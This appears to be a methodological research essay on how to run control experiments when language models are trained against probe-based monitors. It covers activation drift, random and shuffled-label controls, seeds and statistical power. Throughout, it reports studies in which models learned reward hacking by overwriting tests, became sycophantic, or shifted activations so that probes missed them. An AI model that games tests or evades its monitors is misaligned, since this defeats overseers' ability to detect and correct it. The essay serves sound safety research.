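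The retrained models almost never refused outright. Much of what replaced the harmful answers was broken text, particularly from Mistral. Asked for bomb-making instructions, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A low harmfulness score from the judge is correct for all of these responses, but few developers would want a model to respond this way.

The honesty results were better. On a test that pressures models to contradict their stated beliefs, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent.

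## Control runs with the penalty removed or replaced

The tests of behaviour and detectability compare a trained model with the model it started from. The task loss also changes the model, so some of the difference would have appeared without the penalty. Suppose a probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 during a penalised run. If it falls to 0.87 in an otherwise identical run with λ = 0, the penalty accounts for 0.02 of the drop and ordinary training for the other 0.08.

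No log from the penalised run can replace the second run, because the penalty also altered the task gradients in that log.

### Drift without a penalty

Estimates of how much ordinary training damages a probe range from almost nothing to complete failure.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares four base models with successors made by further training. Each model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. This direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees after instruction tuning and by 31 to 35 degrees after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). A probe fitted on the base model still ranked prompts about as well on the successors, with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.027.

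The probe's threshold held up less well. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. A rotated direction, intact ranking and shifted scores can all occur without a penalty, so finding them after a penalised run does not show that the penalty caused them.

Probes can perform worse after post-training even when they are retrained on the post-trained model. *Represented but misread* found this at the last token position in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

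*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the most extreme drift, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the old and new activations restored them in all nine cases, while rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Fitting the map requires activations from both versions of the model on the same texts but no labels, so it could be useful for properties such as deception, where labels are hard to get.

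Because the range is so wide, a developer can't use an estimate of ordinary drift from another project. The estimate has to come from the same model, data and optimiser settings as the penalised run.

### The controls

Each control keeps part of the penalised setup and removes the rest. The last one in the table involves no training at all.

| Control | What follows if the same effect appears in it |
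|---|---|
| λ = 0, with the probe's score still logged | The effect doesn't need the penalty |
| Penalty on a random direction, with the same gradient norm | Any extra gradient of that size is enough |
| Penalty from a probe fitted to shuffled labels | It doesn't matter what the probe detects |
| Probe score treated as a constant | The effect doesn't need a gradient through the probe |
| Penalty on the same behaviour, judged from outputs | The effect doesn't need a penalty on activations |
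| Selection among samples from the original model | The effect doesn't need any change in the weights |

The most important control is the run with λ = 0. The developer should save checkpoints at the same steps as in the main run and apply the same judge and the same kinds of probe to both runs.

Sometimes this control needs no extra training run. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the objective had no task loss, only the probe loss and a term that penalised departures from the original model's outputs on harmless instructions. The second term and its gradient are both zero at the start of training. Without the probe loss, the model would have stayed essentially unchanged, so the original model is already the right comparison.

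### Random directions and shuffled labels

A penalty adds an extra gradient to every training step, which may affect training whatever its direction. It can slow learning of the task, trigger gradient clipping or act as a regulariser. A control run that penalises a random direction in activation space tests for these effects.

A random direction of the same length as w can still give a penalty gradient of a different size, because the gradient also depends on how much the earlier weights can move the activations along each direction. It is better to rescale the control's penalty gradient at each step to the norm of g_pen logged at that step of the penalised run. Even then, AdamW may turn gradients of equal norm into updates of different lengths, so it's worth comparing the lengths of u_pen too.

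A random direction is a weak control because, in a large layer, it is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions from activations in 472 combinations of concept and model. This suppressed the concept's separation at about 2,500 times the median rate for random directions. The paper attributes the tiny effect of the random directions to the number of dimensions, so the ratio provides little evidence about the concepts.

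It therefore helps to confirm that the control changed the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 derailed responses in the first half and 23 in the second. It also changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, respectively, so the control affected the model's output but had little or no effect on derailment.

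Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check during training in *Shifting the Gradient*. They studied preventative steering, which adds a vector for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model trains on data showing that trait, then removes the vector after training. This is meant to reduce how much of the trait the weights learn. After training on "evil" responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 92 out of 100 for evil without the method and 33 with it. With a random vector of the same length, the score was 98% of what it was without the method. The random vector had raised the loss on the training data almost as much as the evil vector did (from 3.70 to 3.94, compared with 3.97), so being too weak doesn't explain why it failed to protect the model.

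They also tried prompts in place of vectors. Prompts that asked for a different trait, sycophancy, retained 66% of the evil score on average, but scores for individual prompts ranged from 12 to 84. Someone who tried only one prompt could have concluded either that any prompt works or that none does. For the same reason, several draws of random directions or shuffled labels are much better than one.

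A probe fitted to shuffled labels matches the real probe more closely than a random direction does. It is fitted to the same activations by the same procedure, so it tends to pick up directions along which real texts differ. With 500 examples and more than 1,000 activations per example, it can usually separate the shuffled labels in its own training data, though it will perform at chance on new text. Its scores may be distributed differently from the real probe's, which is another reason to match gradient norms rather than λ.

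A useful alternative is to penalize a probe trained on real labels for an unrelated property. The study of probe transfer built 38 directions from such labels, including whether a prompt begins with "How" and whether it is longer than the median. Under distillation, most of these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for length rotated more. A penalty on a length probe would test whether penalizing any property a probe can read damages the toxicity probe.

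In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of shuffled labels is a monitor that penalises responses at random. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. They simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels.

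A response earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it, which cancelled the reward for passing. When hacking emerged, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded.

| Monitor | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 50% accurate | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The 50% monitor lowers both rewards by 1.5, so the gap between them stays at 1.95 and the model has, on average, no incentive to stop hacking. If hacking fell anyway, the cause would have to be noise or the size of the penalty.

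The 70% and 90% monitors separate evasion from inaccuracy, which a run with λ = 0 can't do. Their errors are random, so the model has no pattern to exploit. They suppressed hacks and preserved performance as well as or better than a real probe and a real language-model judge that started with equal or higher accuracy.

### Constant scores and output-based penalties

In supervised training on fixed text, treating the probe's score as a constant removes the whole penalty gradient, so this control is the same as a run with λ = 0. It is informative only when the model writes its own responses.

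Putting the penalty in the reward, with no gradient through the probe, doesn't keep the activations fixed if the probe reads the model being trained. Wong and colleagues trained models this way, then ran the same text through the original and trained weights. The probe's score was 0.24 lower on average with the trained weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and their activations shifted later.

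When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, some models still learned to hack, but their activations did not shift in this way. This suggests that the penalty, rather than learning to hack, caused the shift. The comparison is imperfect because hacks that get past such a filter have low scores to begin with, so their scores have less room to fall.

Replacing the activation penalty with one based on outputs tests whether a change in detectability comes from penalising activations or from changing the behaviour. If recall fell only because the easy cases disappeared, it will fall by the same amount in a run that penalises insults flagged by a text classifier and reduces them equally.

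The judge that supplies this penalty shouldn't also grade the result, or the control will look better than it is. The two runs should also end up with similar behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes a version of this control, in which DPO and probe training used the same pairs of harmful and harmless responses. Probe training gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness with small datasets, and the two methods were comparable only at 5,000 pairs. For detectability, however, the paper compares its new probes with probes on the original model, not on the DPO model.

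Where exact labels exist, using them in place of the monitor shows the most that any penalty of that form could achieve. When Wong and colleagues used true labels to drop every successful hack from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten seeds. The labels didn't cover failed attempts to overwrite the tests, or responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and training reinforced those instead. If a probe had supplied the labels, many people would have said the model had learned to evade it.

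### Selection without training

The last control does not change the weights. The original model writes N responses to each prompt, and a script keeps the one with the best combined score. The way the model represents a given text therefore cannot have changed, so if the probe misses more bad responses after selection, the cause must be the text of the selected responses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used this as their main experiment. Their target was a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Such models can favour flattery. They fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the reward model's activations and subtracted its score S from the reward R:

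R̂ = R − λ·S

A separate model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest R̂.

To choose λ, they measured how much R and S varied among 32 comments on the same poem, across a set of calibration poems. They then set λ so that the average standard deviation of λ·S was 0.75 times that of R. Using the variation within each poem is sensible because selection depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. If R and S are uncorrelated, the penalty accounts for 0.75²/(1 + 0.75²), or 36%, of the variance in the combined score.

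To measure sycophancy, they asked the model for comments on each poem three times: with no opinion from the user, with "I really like the poem" and with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 compared the comments given after each stated opinion with the neutral ones, and they recorded how often the former were more positive. The gap between the two rates is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion. For Starling-LM, another model they tested, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 17.5% of cases when they reversed the order of the two comments, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

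On 300 poems, selecting by the plain reward from the UltraRM model widened the gap as N grew, while selecting by that reward with the probe's score subtracted narrowed it. The probe therefore changed the behaviour without any training.

In a smaller test on 100 poems with a different reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed under the plain reward too, but it narrowed faster with the probe. If Papadatos and Freedman had tested only the combined reward, they would have credited the probe with the whole improvement.

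Selection can change outputs much less than training can. With N = 32, no response can become more than 32 times as likely as before, so behaviour that the original model almost never produces stays rare. This experiment also did not test whether a generator can hide its internal states, because the probe read a frozen reward model. To use selection as a control for a penalty on the generator itself, one would run the samples through the original generator and apply the penalty's probe there. Goodfire later used probe scores for both selection and training, so its results can show how much training adds to selection in the same setup.

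### Seeds, data order and matching

The main run and its control should share a random seed, so that they start from the same adapter weights and see the same examples in the same order. Supervised runs can then process identical batches throughout. In reinforcement learning, the prompts still match, but the two runs' responses diverge soon after the first update.

Using the same seed for the control and penalized runs can make a result look better than it is if the probe was trained on data from the control. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to hacks from three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. When they reused those three seeds, no run learned to hack and the activations didn't shift. In seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but its score on the same text fell by 0.32. With only the three original seeds, the probe would have seemed immune to drift.

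Comparing the runs at the same step can also mislead. If the penalty slows learning by a third, the penalised model at step 900 has learned about as much of the task as the control at step 600. It may be less toxic and have drifted less simply because it has learned less. Developers should therefore compare the runs both at the same step and at the same task performance. Reward is a poor measure of performance when cheating earns reward. Wong and colleagues instead measured performance with the loophole closed. They also trained a model with the loophole closed throughout, which shows how far performance could have risen without hacking.

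The penalty's effect is the change in the main run minus the change in the control. If both runs start from the same model, the starting values cancel, leaving the difference between the final values. This subtraction works for rates and AUROCs but not for angles or distances. If one run moves the average activation 3 units in one direction and the other moves it 3 units in a perpendicular direction, subtracting the distances gives zero, although the two averages are about 4.2 units apart. For drift, the developer should compare the two trained models directly on the same text.

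### The toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz ran controls for both of their methods. They measured toxicity on 100 held-out prompts and used three kinds of probe, with two held-out and two retrained probes in each case.

| Training | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
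| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

All three DPO runs reduced toxicity from 0.23. Surprisingly, detection fell most in the run that used no probe. Without this control, the held-out probes' drop in detection after training with one probe might have looked like evasion.

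Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe-chosen pairs gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe reads. I doubt this explanation, because the probe affects DPO only through the choice of pairs.

The differences may also have more mundane explanations. The text classifier that chose the pairs also graded toxicity, which favours the classifier run on that measure. Lower toxicity also leaves fewer toxic examples for fitting and testing probes. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 responses, the classifier run had only 11 toxic ones, and its AUROC of 0.770 has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap to the one-probe run is then about 1.6 standard errors, and the gap to the ten-probe run is about 2.5. The second gap is large enough to take seriously, but each figure comes from a single training run.

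The classifier run also trained against toxicity, so it isn't a λ = 0 control either. DPO has no λ to set to zero, so the nearest equivalent would be to choose the preferred response in each pair at random. This would show how DPO affects probes when the pairs carry no information about toxicity.

The fine-tuning experiment does have a true λ = 0 run. Training on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it. The penalised runs learned the training text almost as well as the control, with perplexities of 33.4 and 33.6 against 33.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. It was about 39 before training, so the run with one probe made roughly 97% of the control's progress on the loss. If toxicity rises in proportion to that progress, slower learning explains about 0.005 of the 0.03 difference.

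The rest could easily be chance. With 100 prompts per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.38 × 0.62/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.07

The observed difference is less than half of that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.16. By contrast, the rise from 0.22 to 0.38 in the control is about 2.5 standard errors. There is decent evidence that the training data made the model more toxic and almost none that the penalty helped.

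Their search for a good λ supports this reading. They tried four penalty weights from 1 to 1,000 with each of three ways of combining ten probes. The twelve toxicity rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 for λ = 0 in that experiment. The average over the three methods was 0.37 at both λ = 1 and λ = 1,000. An effective penalty would normally have a larger effect at 1,000 times the weight, although AdamW's rescaling weakens that expectation. The λ = 0 rate differs by 0.02 between the two experiments, which is most of the size of the effect they were looking for.

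The detection results for fine-tuning are equally unclear. Compared with the control, the penalty from one probe lowered the training probe's AUROC by 0.032 and raised the retrained probes' AUROC by 0.015. This is the pattern to expect if the model slightly evades the training probe alone, but with about 35 toxic responses per run, differences this small are within the noise.

### Prompts and seeds

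Detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.65)/0.03² ≈ 4,000

prompts per arm. This assumes that the two arms are independent samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the analysis can pair the results, which removes the variation due to some prompts being more provocative than others.

Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts get a toxic response from both models, 8 only from the control and 5 only from the penalised model. The totals are still 38 and 35, but only the 13 prompts on which the models disagree affect the comparison. The standard error is then about √13/100, or 0.036, roughly half the unpaired figure. With this much agreement, about 1,100 prompts would be enough instead of 4,000. Wehner and Fritz give only the totals, so the true overlap is unknown.

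More prompts give a more precise comparison between two particular models. They can't show whether the penalty caused the difference, because two runs with the same λ and different seeds would differ as well. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true toxicity rate between such runs. With S seeds per arm and n different prompts for each seed, the squared standard error of the difference is about

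(2σ² + 0.46/n)/S

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table shows three ways to allocate 4,000 responses per arm, assuming σ is 0.03, a made-up but plausible value.

| Seeds per arm | Prompts per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.017 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.013 |

With one seed, the standard error would be 0.042 even with unlimited prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take at least 16 seeds per arm. Using the same seeds in both arms reduces this number if it makes the paired runs' results positively correlated, which has to be checked.

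Wehner and Fritz ran one seed and warn that their results are noisy. Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for every condition, at 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run. On an easier set of coding problems, only 60% of their unmonitored runs learned to hack. A single control run would therefore have had a 40% chance of showing no hacking, and a single penalised run would have had the same chance of making a useless penalty look effective. Even ten seeds can detect only large effects. A drop from six hacking runs in ten to none is convincing (p ≈ 0.01 in Fisher's exact test), but a drop from six to two is not (p ≈ 0.17).

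### When a control disagrees with the gradient shares

Suppose the probe's score falls by 0.24 in a penalised run, and the running account of both losses attributes 0.18 of this to the penalty's share of the updates and 0.06 to the task's. In the λ = 0 run, the score falls by 0.20. The running account therefore attributes three-quarters of the fall to the penalty, while the comparison between runs shows that adding the penalty increased the fall by only 0.04.

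Both can be right, because the penalty may have moved the weights where the task loss alone would have taken them later. The normalised reward is a one-step example of this, since removing a sizeable penalty share changed nothing. The opposite disagreement is also possible. In the model whose answer depended on x + y, the task gradient moved y, but y would never have moved without the penalty.

Grant and colleagues found a real case of the first kind, though they used ordinary fine-tuning on evil text, with no penalty. During training, they changed the part of the activation gradient along the evil direction at every layer.

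| Change to that part of the gradient | Evil score, evil direction | Evil score, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Forced to push away from the trait | 0.5 | 91.5 |
| Forced to push towards the trait | 96.1 | 91.8 |

Forcing this component of the gradient in either direction changed the outcome, so it can control the trait. But removing it made almost no difference, presumably because the rest of the gradient still trained the model to write evil text. Someone who looked only at the gradients would have overestimated how much training depended on this component.

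The size of a gradient effect also did not reliably predict the model's final behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering shifted the gradient further along the evil direction than prompts asking for evil behaviour did, but the steered model ended with an evil score of 55.8 and the prompted model with 0.9.

Control runs are better evidence of whether a penalty is worth using, provided there are enough seeds, while gradient shares are better evidence of what moved the weights in a particular run. Gradient shares come from the run itself, so they need no second run and have no noise between seeds. They can also reveal a bug, such as a penalty that never reached the weights. If the two methods disagree and there is only one control run, chance is the first explanation to suspect.

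Neither is enough for deciding whether to keep trusting the probe. That takes the independent judge and the recall measurements, applied to both models.
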